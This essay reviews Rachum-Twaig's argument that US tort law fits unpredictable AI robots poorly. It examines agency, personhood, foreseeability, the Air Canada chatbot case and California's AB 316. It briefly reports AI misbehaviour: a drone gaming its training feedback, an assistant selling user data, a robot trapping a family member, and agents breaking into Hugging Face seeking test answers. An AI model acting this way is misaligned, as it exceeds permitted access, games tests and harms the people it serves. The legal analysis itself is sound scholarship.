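# Omri Rachum-Twaig's case that existing tort law does not fit AI-based robots

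## The article and the robots it is about

Tort law requires a person who wrongfully harms another to pay compensation, independently of any contract between them. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, published in the University of Illinois Law Review in 2020, the Israeli legal scholar Omri Rachum-Twaig argues that American tort law cannot properly assign liability for robots that run on artificial intelligence and act in ways that humans cannot foresee or cannot explain. He has two main reasons. First, a robot is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it, and he thinks that often no human is connected to its acts in the way that liability for another's conduct requires. Second, liability usually depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the harm, and he thinks that often nobody could with these robots.

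Rachum-Twaig finds negligence, product liability, strict liability and compulsory insurance all inadequate. He proposes presuming that designers, operators or users were negligent unless they met certain fixed duties, such as monitoring the robot, building in an emergency brake, and supporting and patching it after sale. Those who met the duties would have a "quasi-safe harbor" in which product liability no longer applies and the victim has to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

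Rachum-Twaig practises and teaches law. In the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Interview with Omri Rachum-Twaig*, he recalls going to law school after a career as a performing musician. He wrote his doctorate on copyright at Tel Aviv University. He was later a post-doctoral fellow at the centre, which is part of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the article came out of a project there. The project began closer to the centre's usual work on security. One question in its outline, *Product Liability in the Age of Connected Devices and Artificial Intelligence*, is whether the maker of an internet-connected device should be strictly liable when someone breaches the device's security. The article focuses more on machine-learning robots than on hacked devices. Around the same time, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, also held that existing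 liability law is poorly suited to cases where the harmful conduct or the harm itself is unforeseeable.

### The tort law one needs

On the economic view, which Rachum-Twaig mostly adopts, tort law exists to keep down the combined cost of accidents and precautions. People have a reason to prevent harm if they know they will have to pay for it. On the rival view, corrective justice, the injurer must compensate the victim to repair the wrong he did by breaking a duty he owed that person. Both views leave some losses with the victim, and Rachum-Twaig accepts that. He rejects law professor David Vladeck's position that victims should be compensated for any harm AI causes. His complaint is that courts lack a sound way of deciding which losses to shift from victims, and to whom.

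Most accident cases depend on fault. Under negligence, the default rule, a victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused the victim harm. A driver who hits a cyclist is liable if he was reading a text message, but not if he was driving with all reasonable care. Strict liability does not depend on fault. For example, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity (blasting with explosives is the textbook case) is liable for the resulting harm even after taking the utmost care to prevent it.

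Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated it, or would have anticipated that type of harm. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) gives the example of a 1949 case in which a rat played an unlikely part in causing a gasoline explosion. The court imposed liability even though nobody could have predicted the rat's involvement, because an explosion is the kind of accident that anyone handling gasoline ought to guard against.

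Judges have made most American tort law, state by state and case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, summarises it in volumes called Restatements, which courts rely on heavily but can depart from. Rachum-Twaig argues mainly from the Restatements and legal scholarship and cites hardly any court decisions, so he tests the doctrine as scholars write it down, not how judges would adapt it in an actual injury case.

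### What counts as an AI-based robot

His definition takes several steps, and the reach of the thesis depends on it.

Rachum-Twaig starts from *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo describes a robot as an artificial object or system that, to some degree, senses the world, processes what it senses, and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera is not a robot because it does not act on the world, and a remote-controlled car with a camera is not one because the person holding the controls does the processing. Calo expects three qualities of robots to trouble lawyers: they generally have bodies and so can injure people, they behave in useful ways that nobody anticipated ("emergence"), and people respond to them as though they were social beings.

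Rachum-Twaig keeps emergence in his definition of a robot but drops the requirement of a physical body. He thinks that whether a machine is physical or digital makes no special difference to tort liability, and that a program without a body can raise the same difficulties. He follows the Stanford legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2019), who in *Remedies for Robots* count any hardware or software that exhibits intelligent behaviour as a robot. This definition includes chatbots such as Tay, the example that opens his article. Microsoft designed Tay to pick up conversational skills from Twitter users, and shut it down in March 2016 after it produced a run of racist and misogynistic tweets.

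He then splits Lemley and Casey's definition in two. The *robot* is the nonhuman agent, whose acts are distinct from those of the people who coded it. The *AI* is the program the robot runs on, and this is the part he cares about.

For much of the history of AI, engineers wrote a program's rules by hand. Lemley and Casey give the example of a rule that if something is a dog, it has four legs. Anyone can read such a rule and see what the machine will do with it, but the rule misclassifies a dog that has lost a leg unless a programmer thought of that case beforehand. Programmers can think of nearly every case in a warehouse, but not on a city street. Machine learning gets round this problem by having engineers specify a goal instead. The program tries things more or less at random, gets feedback on which attempts came closer, and adjusts its own instructions accordingly. This gives engineers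 less control over what the program does. Lemley and Casey describe a drone that was being trained to fly to the centre of a circle, but that would turn round and leave when it was near the edge. The engineers eventually worked out that whenever the drone had strayed outside during tests, someone had switched it off and carried it back in, so it had learned from the feedback that flying out was a good way of getting to the middle.

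Rachum-Twaig therefore defines AI as the program that causes a robot to act in a manner that is "inherently, either unexplainable or unforeseeable to humans". In the interview, he gives the example of a personal assistant that sells its user's personal data while running an everyday errand, because that is the most efficient way to get the errand done. Neither the user nor the designer told it to sell the data.

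The "or" makes this definition rather broad. The drone's behaviour was unforeseen, but its engineers could explain it afterwards. The makers of an image classifier, by contrast, may know its error rate precisely and still be unable to explain any particular mistake. Both machines would literally meet the definition, but the classifier poses much less of a problem for a court deciding whether its makers should have expected errors. Rachum-Twaig partly concedes this when he says that a self-driving car might run a red light for no explicable reason and still cause a foreseeable crash. Most of his argument therefore depends on the unforeseeability condition.

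### How much of the spectrum he claims

Rachum-Twaig argues that existing tort law is a poor fit for only some products that use AI. Quoting the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, he says that AI "is a spectrum". A robot is more predictable when its goal is precise and its surroundings are simple and regular, and less predictable when its goal is vague and it operates among many people and other machines. He also expects programs that learn from examples labelled by humans to be more predictable than those that learn from unlabelled data, and programs that keep learning new skills to be the least stable. (The point about labels is only a rough guide, because a network that learned from labelled data can be just as opaque as one that did not.) Where a robot's conduct raises neither of his two problems, he wants current doctrine to apply.

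The most striking exclusion is the autonomous vehicle, which had dominated the legal literature on robots. Rachum-Twaig does not think cars are representative, because they drive under strict rules and have very specific goals, so at least some of their behaviour is largely predictable or can be explained afterwards. He suggests that this may be why his conclusions differ from those of scholars who start with cars. He has since partly returned to them. In *Human Liability in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachum-Twaig and Perl (2025) complain that negligence and product liability doctrines are hard to apply to cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and otherwise hand control to a human. They list foreseeability and the unpredictability of AI decisions among the causes.

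He also admitted that his definition "may not accurately describe contemporary AI-based robots", or may fit only parts of the technology of 2020. He believed his principles would apply to future machines that fully met the definition, and to some uses of existing machines.

### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

An obvious worry is that if AI is by definition whatever makes a robot act unforeseeably or inexplicably, and tort doctrines require foreseeable harm, then much of the misfit follows from the definition, without any examination of actual robots. Rachum-Twaig even heads the relevant part of the article "Unforeseeable Outcomes by Definition".

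Rachum-Twaig has a reason for defining it that way. If designers could predict every choice a product would face and settle each one in advance, a list of rules would be enough and they would have no use for AI. Anyone who wants AI wants a machine that can go beyond what its designers settled, and so has to accept significant unpredictability. He considers the reply that designers could add overriding ground rules, such as a rule against killing. He says a few of these may be possible, but enough of them to make every act foreseeable would defeat the purpose of machine learning.

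That is a fair argument that designers cannot list a robot's acts in advance, but it does not yet show that they cannot anticipate the harm. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is one of the systems Lemley and Casey class as hand-written. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves in that match, since they would have had to play as well as it did. But they could predict that it would play legal chess, and probably play it well. Uncertainty about particular acts is thus older than machine learning, and designers can face it while still knowing a lot about the range of things that might happen.

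A more charitable reading is that the thesis is conditional, claiming only that tort law will have trouble with a robot if it is like this. The argument is then not circular, but much depends on how many real robots are like this, and the article offers little evidence about that. Its two opening cases are Tay and a pair of Facebook chatbots that drifted into unintelligible exchanges, and Rachum-Twaig himself calls their implications relatively harmless.

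The word "inherently" is open to a different objection. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, argues that opacity and unpredictability are not inherent in advanced AI but result from choices by developers, who often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability and predictability. If that is right, a person chose the feature that Rachum-Twaig treats as given, and a court can ask whether the choice was reasonable. He could answer that there was no real choice, since a predictable version would not work. That answer is strong for a robot that drives through a city, but it looks much weaker for one that decides when to lock a front door.

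On the whole, the definition fits the AI agents of 2026 better than it fitted most products of 2020. These agents are software that carries out tasks with limited human oversight, not "agents" in the agency-law sense of people who act on another's behalf. They need no body, and people give them loosely worded goals in open surroundings, where Rachum-Twaig expects predictability to be lowest. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* anticipates that developers will soon argue in court that a harm was unforeseeable because the path to it was novel or obscure. But familiarity with a kind of failure makes it easier to foresee. A lawyer may know very well that an AI tool might produce a false citation without knowing which one will be false. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which deals with AI fabrications in lawyers' court filings, argues that fabrication can be a calculable consequence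 of a model's architecture and its input, and is better understood as a foreseeable engineering risk than as an accident.

### The home-safety robot

One of Rachum-Twaig's hypothetical cases is useful for testing each branch of the law. A household has an AI-based bodyguard or home-safety robot that controls who may enter. The robot comes to classify a family member as a burglar and locks that person in the house. This could amount to false imprisonment, the tort of confining someone without lawful authority. Rachum-Twaig uses the two-sentence example to illustrate a loss of autonomy rather than injury or property damage. He adds in a footnote that the robot might be doing something "positive" by trying to prevent what it has classed as an unauthorised entry. He compares the outcome to a cyberattack on an Austrian hotel in which, on his account, ransomware locked guests in their rooms, though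 human criminals were to blame for that attack.

Rachum-Twaig does not say who made the robot, who set it up, or how it came to make the mistake. The last of these determines whether it is an AI-based robot in his sense. Perhaps the designers wrote a rule to bolt the doors if the camera does not recognise a face. Then only the face recognition was learned, a person chose the locking, and the device is close to the ordinary end of his spectrum. Or perhaps the designers gave the robot only the goal of protecting the household from intruders, and it learned by trial and error to trap them inside, a tactic that nobody wrote down and that may not have occurred to anyone.

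## Who answers for what the robot did

The family member whom the robot locked in needs someone other than the robot to sue. Tort law attaches liability to an "actor", meaning a person whose conduct is in question. Courts long ago accepted corporations as persons for this purpose, but they have not accepted machines. In a 1984 case about a robotic pitching machine, a federal appeals court remarked that "robots cannot be sued". Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, points out that this is not quite true, because a court can sometimes proceed against an object as property. But the victim would then recover at most the value of the robot.

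She could sue a human in negligence or product liability for his own wrongdoing, such as designing the robot carelessly. Rachum-Twaig first considers vicarious liability, which would make a human pay for the robot's conduct as an employer pays for an employee's. If a restaurant's delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the restaurant is liable even if it hired and trained him impeccably. Vicarious liability would suit the victim of an AI-based robot very well, because she would not have to show that the defendant himself had been careless.

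### Looking for a principal

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the relationship arises when the principal shows that he wants the agent to act for him and under his control, and the agent consents. As Rachum-Twaig says, this presupposes two persons who can each make decisions, though he is willing to overlook that. A principal can express his wishes through conduct as well as words, and Rachum-Twaig suggests in a footnote that the law might extend to a machine capable of understanding those wishes.

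He then asks who the principal would be. If a company runs the robot itself, the robot may well be acting on the company's behalf, whether or not the company also designed it. If a customer operates the robot, the customer may be the principal, and in that case the designer probably is not.

Even after identifying a principal, the victim still has to show that the principal is liable. The principal may be directly liable, for instance because he was negligent in selecting, supervising or controlling the agent. Vicarious liability instead requires the agent to be an employee acting within the scope of the job. Under the Restatement, an agent counts as an employee if the principal controls how the work is done, or has the right to. Rachum-Twaig asks whether we can reasonably say that a principal controls a robot when the principal cannot predict what it will do, and perhaps cannot explain it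 afterwards. He leaves this as a question, but he clearly thinks the answer is often no.

The definition doesn't seem to support his argument enough, because it requires only a *right* to control. A hospital can be vicariously liable for a surgeon it employs because it is entitled to tell her how to work, even though its managers cannot predict her every decision and may not understand the ones they hear about. Vicarious liability would be of little use if it lapsed whenever an employee did something unexpected.

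A stronger version of his argument is that a right to give instructions matters only if instructions reliably change what the other party does. The owner of a security firm can tell a human guard never to lock anybody in and expect the guard to understand what that covers. A robot that learned its tactics by trial and error might respond to the same instruction by leaving the door unlocked and blocking the hallway instead. But this is a difference of degree, and operators can reduce it. Rachum-Twaig says later in the article that a duty to monitor robots could help to establish the control that vicarious liability requires. If monitoring is enough to establish control, unpredictability by itself does not rule it out.

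He also concedes that a business using an AI-based robot to serve drinks at a diner may well be the robot's principal if the robot harms a customer during the meal. He expressly extends this to "proper" AI-based robots as well as partly autonomous ones, so the robot at the diner may be as unpredictable as any other. The business seems to be the principal because the robot is doing the business's work on the business's premises. This leaves him claiming only that there will be "many more circumstances" in which no human is the principal. He gives no example here, and it is hard to know how many there are.

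Suppose a security company supplies the home-safety robot as a subscription service and monitors it remotely. This resembles the diner case, and the company is the natural principal. Trapping intruders was the robot's job, so it was probably acting within the scope of its "employment" even though it trapped the wrong person. An employee usually leaves that scope only by acting independently, with no intent to serve the employer.

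If the household bought the robot outright, the most likely principal is the family member who set it up, so the victim would be suing her husband or her mother. The designer, who had no further involvement after selling the robot, is not a principal on Rachum-Twaig's account. This leaves a gap in vicarious liability, but the law has never relied on vicarious liability to hold manufacturers liable. It uses product liability for that, so the gap matters only if product liability fails too.

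Every version has a further problem. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a tort that an employee committed. If a robot is not an actor, it cannot commit a tort, so strictly speaking there is nothing for anybody to be vicariously liable for. A court would have to ask whether the robot's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it. Courts already ask a similar question in agency law about acts that the principal authorised, so this would not be a radical extension, but a court would still have to make it.

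### An agent or a tool?

Vladeck and another legal scholar, Anat Lior, have used agency law to connect machines to humans, though they disagree about how far it applies.

Vladeck considered the machines of 2014 agents or instruments of the people and companies behind them, because their decisions could be traced back to human design and programming. He cites the litigation over surgical robots, in which nobody had claimed that the robot itself was liable. But he thought this reasoning would fail for fully autonomous machines. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. An agent who defies the principal and pursues his own ends is no longer acting as an agent, so Vladeck argues that HAL had become the agent of no one, the idea behind his essay's title.

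Rachum-Twaig questions whether thinking of AI products as somebody's agents would make the law easy to apply to them. But he supposes that Vladeck might agree with him about fully AI-based products, and he seems to be right. They see much the same problem and differ mainly on the remedy, since Vladeck would compensate the victim anyway.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Lior would treat every AI system as a "judgment-proof" agent, meaning one with no money to pay damages, and would make its human principal strictly liable under the rule that applies to employers. Lior reasons that a victim can do little to protect herself from somebody else's AI and that liability cannot usefully deter the AI, so it can push only the principal to take precautions. Lior also thinks unpredictability makes an AI system *more* like a human agent, because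 people are unpredictable too and agency law developed to govern them.

Lior seems to have the stronger argument on that point. It is harder to say who the principal is. Lior's candidates are owners, operators, designers, trainers and programmers, and several of them may have been involved with the same robot. Lemley and Casey warn that moving responsibility from the robot to the humans is "easier said than done". They say that courts and companies have already found it very hard to divide responsibility for self-driving cars between designers and downstream operators. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* also starts from the problems that emergent behaviour causes for foreseeability and turns to vicarious liability to solve them.

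The American Law Institute took a much simpler view in 2006, in a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement of Agency. It said that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent because programs are "at present" just instruments of the people using them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's legal position is the same as with any other tool. Rachum-Twaig's discussion of agency cites this section for its definition of a person but does not mention the comment.

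The comment helps Rachum-Twaig in one way, since it rules out vicarious liability for a robot's acts. But it also makes vicarious liability unnecessary. When a chainsaw injures someone, we don't look for its principal. We ask what the user and the makers did, and their liability doesn't have to depend on another person's act. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, defends a broader position along these lines, rejecting the common assumption that opacity and unpredictability make AI uniquely disruptive and existing liability rules inadequate.

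Lior objects that the words "at present" date from 2006, and that AI has since outgrown the description. That may be true, but it does not obviously defeat the tool view, since being clever does not stop something from being a tool, and the comment already covers surprising malfunctions. The main limit of the tool view is that it does not by itself make anybody liable. The user of a chainsaw, for example, is usually liable for an injury only if he was careless. So if the robot is a tool, the victim has plenty of people to sue but must still prove fault or a defect. Rachum-Twaig's second reason, foreseeability, bears on whether she can.

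### Making the robot a legal person

If the problem is that a robot is not a person, the law could grant it personhood. Rachum-Twaig neither proposes this nor opposes it on principle. He says that it "seems almost impossible" to attribute personhood to robots now or in the near future, "at least legally". He acknowledges, as other scholars have suggested, that recognising some kind of culpability or agency in robots could fill the gaps he has found. He means his own remedy to serve until the question "can be revisited, presumably a decade or more from now", which is 2030 at the earliest, counting from 2020.

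The case for personhood rests on the fact that legal persons need not be human. Corporations can own property, make contracts and be sued, and lawmakers gave them that status because it was useful. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Vladeck described how this could work for a self-driving car. The car itself would hold an insurance policy, perhaps paid for jointly by the manufacturer, the suppliers and the buyer, and a switch would disable the car if the policy lapsed. An injured person could sue the car without having to identify a principal behind it, because the law would treat the car as its own principal.

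The main objection to robot personhood is that a robot owns nothing, so a judgment against it is worthless and the people who profit from it go free. Lior compares AI to a company that is always insolvent and suggests that liability then passes to its shareholders, but limited liability usually stops the creditors of a company with no assets from collecting from its owners. Critics fear the same result with robots. Lior also worries that duties will bring rights, because if a robot can owe damages for hurting a human, it seems natural that a human could owe damages for hurting a robot. The European Commission left the Parliament's idea of robot personhood out of its 2018 AI strategy.

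Vladeck's compulsory insurance is a good answer to the objection that robots have no assets to pay damages. But if humans pay the premiums, it is unclear what personhood adds. A legislature could require the same insurance and let victims claim on it directly, without making the car a legal person.

Some American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids governmental bodies to grant or recognise it. While such laws stand, the robot will not be the defendant, as Rachum-Twaig already assumed, but the laws do not specify which human will be.

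### Blaming the machine in practice

The best-known attempt to blame the machine was Air Canada's. In 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral, and the airline's website chatbot wrongly stated that customers could pay full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found for Moffatt in February 2024. According to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024), the tribunal held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

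Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as just another part of the website. Commentators often attribute the "separate legal entity" wording to Air Canada, but the passage of the decision quoted in *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Low, 2024) shows that it was the tribunal's.

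The tribunal adopted this tool view without apparent difficulty. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. But the decision is weak evidence against Rachum-Twaig. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, and it does not bind any American court. More importantly, the case resembles the diner example. The airline had put the chatbot on its website to serve its customers, and wrong information about fares is about the most foreseeable harm such a chatbot could cause.

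The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Civil Code to address Artificial Intelligence defences in civil actions* records that the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The law's definition of AI covers systems that influence "physical or virtual environments", so it would apply to the home-safety robot as well as to a chatbot.

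The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the floor vote, reports no examples of a defendant winning with this defence, and cites Moffatt's case as one where a company had tried it. This is some evidence that courts were not struggling to find a human to hold responsible in the way Rachum-Twaig expected, although they had heard few cases about truly autonomous systems. The analysis also quotes a warning that giving AI legal personhood could let the companies that profit from it escape liability.

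The technology industry objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The final text expressly allows such evidence. So in California the designer of the home-safety robot can no longer defend itself by blaming the robot, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the robot would learn to trap people. The victim still has to prove every element of her claim.

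## Negligence when the harm could not be foreseen

The designer of the home-safety robot will say that nobody could have foreseen what happened, and a court will have to ask whether that means the robot's act, the specific harm or the type of harm. Suppose the woman whom the robot locked in is badly burned because she cannot get out during a kitchen fire. The robot's *act* may have been unforeseeable, if it learned a way of trapping people that nobody had thought of. The *specific harm* probably was too, since nobody could have predicted that fire on that evening. But it is much easier to foresee the *type of harm*, which is that someone gets hurt because a robot in charge of the doors will not let them out.

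Rachum-Twaig accepts that foreseeing the type of harm is normally enough. But he expects that once advanced robots reach their "technological peak", even the type of harm will be unforeseeable in many cases, because a machine that learns may become able to cause almost any type of harm.

A court would then have two options, and Rachum-Twaig dislikes both. It could hold that the harm was unforeseeable. Many tort doctrines would then not hold the people behind the robot liable, and the victim would go uncompensated. Or it could hold that whatever these robots do is foreseeable, because everyone knows they might do anything. Foreseeability would then stop limiting liability, and people would have to pay for harms they could not have avoided.

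The second option is less alarming than Rachum-Twaig suggests, at least in negligence. Even if courts treated all robot harms as foreseeable, a designer who had taken reasonable precautions would still win, like the careful driver who hits a cyclist. The designer would lose only the chance to win without anyone examining those precautions. So the dilemma matters less, and a lot depends on whether a court can work out what precautions were reasonable.

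As for the first option, Rachum-Twaig's examples do not show that unforeseeable types of harm are common. Besides the personal assistant that gives away its user's data, he imagines robots that conspire to take over Facebook accounts to get personal information. But an assistant that holds secrets might obviously reveal them, just as a robot that controls doors might lock in the wrong person. This criticism is a little unfair, since nobody can give an example of a future harm that nobody can imagine. He could have given a past example, but Tay does not qualify, because offensive speech is an obvious risk for a chatbot that learns to talk from strangers.

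Rachum-Twaig is more convincing when he says that foreseeability is partly a normative question. Almost any accident can seem unforeseeable if we describe it in enough detail, or foreseeable if we describe it vaguely enough. For example, "the robot wedged a sofa across the hallway during a fire" sounds like a freak event, but "the robot hurt somebody" does not. A court cannot choose between these descriptions on the facts alone.

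Several scholars want courts to define the category of harm fairly broadly. Cecil Abungu discusses two of them in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Herbosch asks whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. These proposals are close to the rule that Rachum-Twaig already accepts, and they leave open how broad a category may be before it covers everything. Courts could sensibly limit it by looking at the powers the designer deliberately gave the robot. A designer who gave a robot control of the doors can hardly call it unforeseeable that the robot would hurt someone by using that control, but he has a much better argument if the robot used an ability that nobody knew it had.

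### Duty

A victim who sues in negligence must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Rachum-Twaig considers this easy to show. He expects courts to find that manufacturers, distributors, operators and even users of AI-based robots owe a general duty to the robots' potential victims. However, Abungu, who cites Rachum-Twaig among the scholars troubled by AI's unpredictability, thinks establishing a duty of care is the most serious obstacle.

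Rachum-Twaig and Abungu disagree partly because they rely on different law. Rachum-Twaig uses the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which presumes a duty and leaves foreseeability to the later elements of negligence. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin do the same. But Abungu points out that most state courts still consider foreseeability when they decide whether there was a duty. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, because it could not have foreseen harm to her.

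This matters because judges decide duty, while juries usually decide breach and proximate cause. In states such as New York, where courts decide duty by looking closely at the particular facts, a developer may be able to end a case before a jury hears it. Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves an urgent heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an odd interaction between its software and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. Abungu wants courts to treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when they decide duty. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful.

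The scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the test for duty of care. They argue that people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee, so a wider duty will not make anyone safer. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at later stages of a negligence claim, that compensating victims matters too, and that a wider duty might encourage general precautions such as more transparent models.

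If Abungu is right about the case law, Rachum-Twaig has understated his argument. But the problem comes from how some states divide the work between judge and jury, and a state can fix that without a special law for robots. Kentucky moved away from the fact-heavy approach in 2013, largely because its judges were dismissing too many claims.

### Breach

Next the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Rachum-Twaig uses the Hand formula, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is a breach if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L).

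In an invented example, a human check before the home-safety robot locks a door would cost $200 per robot and prevent every injury of the kind the woman suffered. Each such injury is a loss of $1,000,000. If P, the chance that an unchecked robot causes the injury over its lifetime, is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss equals the $200 cost of the check. If P is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10, and leaving out the check is not a breach. If P is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1,000, and leaving it out is a breach.

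Rachum-Twaig argues that with AI-based robots nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the size of the loss or the cost of precautions. If the robot's behaviour is unpredictable, its designer cannot know beforehand how likely harm is, and a court cannot say afterwards what the designer should have estimated. The size of the loss is uncertain because the robot may cause new types of harm. Rachum-Twaig even doubts whether there are any precautions to take, and worries that courts will be left asking whether anyone should have built or used the robot at all. He acknowledges a dispute over whether foreseeability formally belongs in the breach analysis, but thinks the difficulty arises either way.

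In the example, a designer who has no idea whether P is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 cannot use the formula. But he only needs to know whether P is above or below 1 in 5,000, not its exact value or what any particular robot will do. Insurers set premiums without knowing which drivers will crash. If 20,000 of these robots have been in people's homes for years and 20 have caused the injury, P is probably near 1 in 1,000, even if nobody can explain any of the 20 cases.

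Data from a fleet of robots has limits, however. If none of the robots has hurt anyone yet, the designer can be 95% confident only that P is below about 3 divided by the number of robots. To put P below 1 in 5,000, he would need about 15,000 robots that had hurt no one, and his first customers would bear the risk while he gathered the data. The calculation also assumes that robots fail independently and do not change. But a robot that keeps learning becomes somewhat different from the one that produced the data, and robots that share a program might all go wrong after the same update. A record of past injuries is also a poor guide to kinds of injury that have never happened.

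Rachum-Twaig is right about new harms and about robots that change quickly. Even then, a court can sometimes decide whether the designer was negligent from the cost of a precaution (B) and the size of the loss (L). If the designer could have fitted a manual door release for $5 to prevent a $1 million loss, the probability of harm (P) would have to be below 1 in 200,000 to excuse him for leaving it out. A designer who says he has no idea what his robot might do cannot credibly claim that P was that low. A manual release also works whatever the robot's reason for locking the door, so nobody has to foresee the reason. Rachum-Twaig's own proposal relies on similar precautions, such as emergency brakes and monitoring, which are useful because they do not depend on predicting a particular act.

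The precaution does not have to be aimed at the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Rachum-Twaig also argues more broadly against using negligence to govern robots. Economists like negligence because it gives both sides a reason to be careful. Injurers take due care to avoid liability, and victims take care because they bear the remaining losses. He says that if courts cannot set the right level of care, neither side gets the right incentive, and courts spend more money trying to settle what due care was. That follows where the plausible values of P lie on both sides of the turning point and no cheap precaution is available. But where a manual release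 costs $5, a court can give designers good guidance without knowing P.

### Causation

The victim must also show that the defendant's carelessness caused her injury. Rachum-Twaig again worries that no human may be linked to the robot's acts, but he supposes that the decision to design, operate or use the robot could count as a legal cause. He still argues that the unforeseeability of the robot's behaviour, and perhaps its inexplicability, could in many cases break the causal link.

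A victim can establish proximate cause even when the injury followed a strange sequence of events. Abungu explains that the test is whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and dislodged a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable. It is hard to see why a strange sequence inside a neural network should weaken a victim's case more than that one did. But a victim can still lose if the type of injury or the chain of events was too unexpected, or if she was outside the zone of risk, and Abungu accepts that different judges might reach opposite conclusions about the same AI accident.

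Inexplicability is mainly a problem of proof. If nobody knows why the robot locked the door, the woman may struggle to show that better testing would have prevented this. Courts have occasionally helped plaintiffs in this position. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), one of the cases Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A court could reason similarly about a designer who failed to make the robot keep usable records, although that would extend the rule.

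### Choosing to build an unpredictable machine

Abungu argues more generally that designers who plead unpredictability chose it. The argument builds on a 2024 article by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about how engineers define problems. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out. The specification leaves out where the water comes from, which implies that the engineer is not responsible for it. Abungu says that AI developers do something similar when they specify a goal and leave the method to the program. Simple decision trees or hand-written rules would be easier to understand, so developers who pass them over should not be excused by the resulting opacity.

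One objection is that opacity and unpredictability are intrinsic to such complex systems. Abungu replies that more thoughtful design could reduce both significantly, and that failing to attempt it is a choice. A second objection is that AI companies spend heavily on research to make their models interpretable. Abungu considers this a reaction to a problem the companies created while putting performance first. A third objection is that the whole industry builds AI this way, which suggests that the practice is reasonable. Abungu answers, correctly, that courts have often held that an industry's customs fall short of reasonable care.

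The reply to the first objection is the weakest. Abungu admits that the transparent alternatives are often less accurate or harder to scale, and later says that the risks of these design choices are "inseparable from the benefits". Rachum-Twaig thinks almost exactly the same, and this leaves courts with the all-or-nothing question he fears, whether anyone should have built the robot at all.

Developers also decide whether the robot may lock a door without asking anyone, how long to test it, and who monitors it afterwards. A jury can judge these decisions more easily because it doesn't have to decide whether the designer should have used a neural network.

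### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The incident closely resembles the scenario Rachum-Twaig imagined in 2020, in which robots steal accounts.

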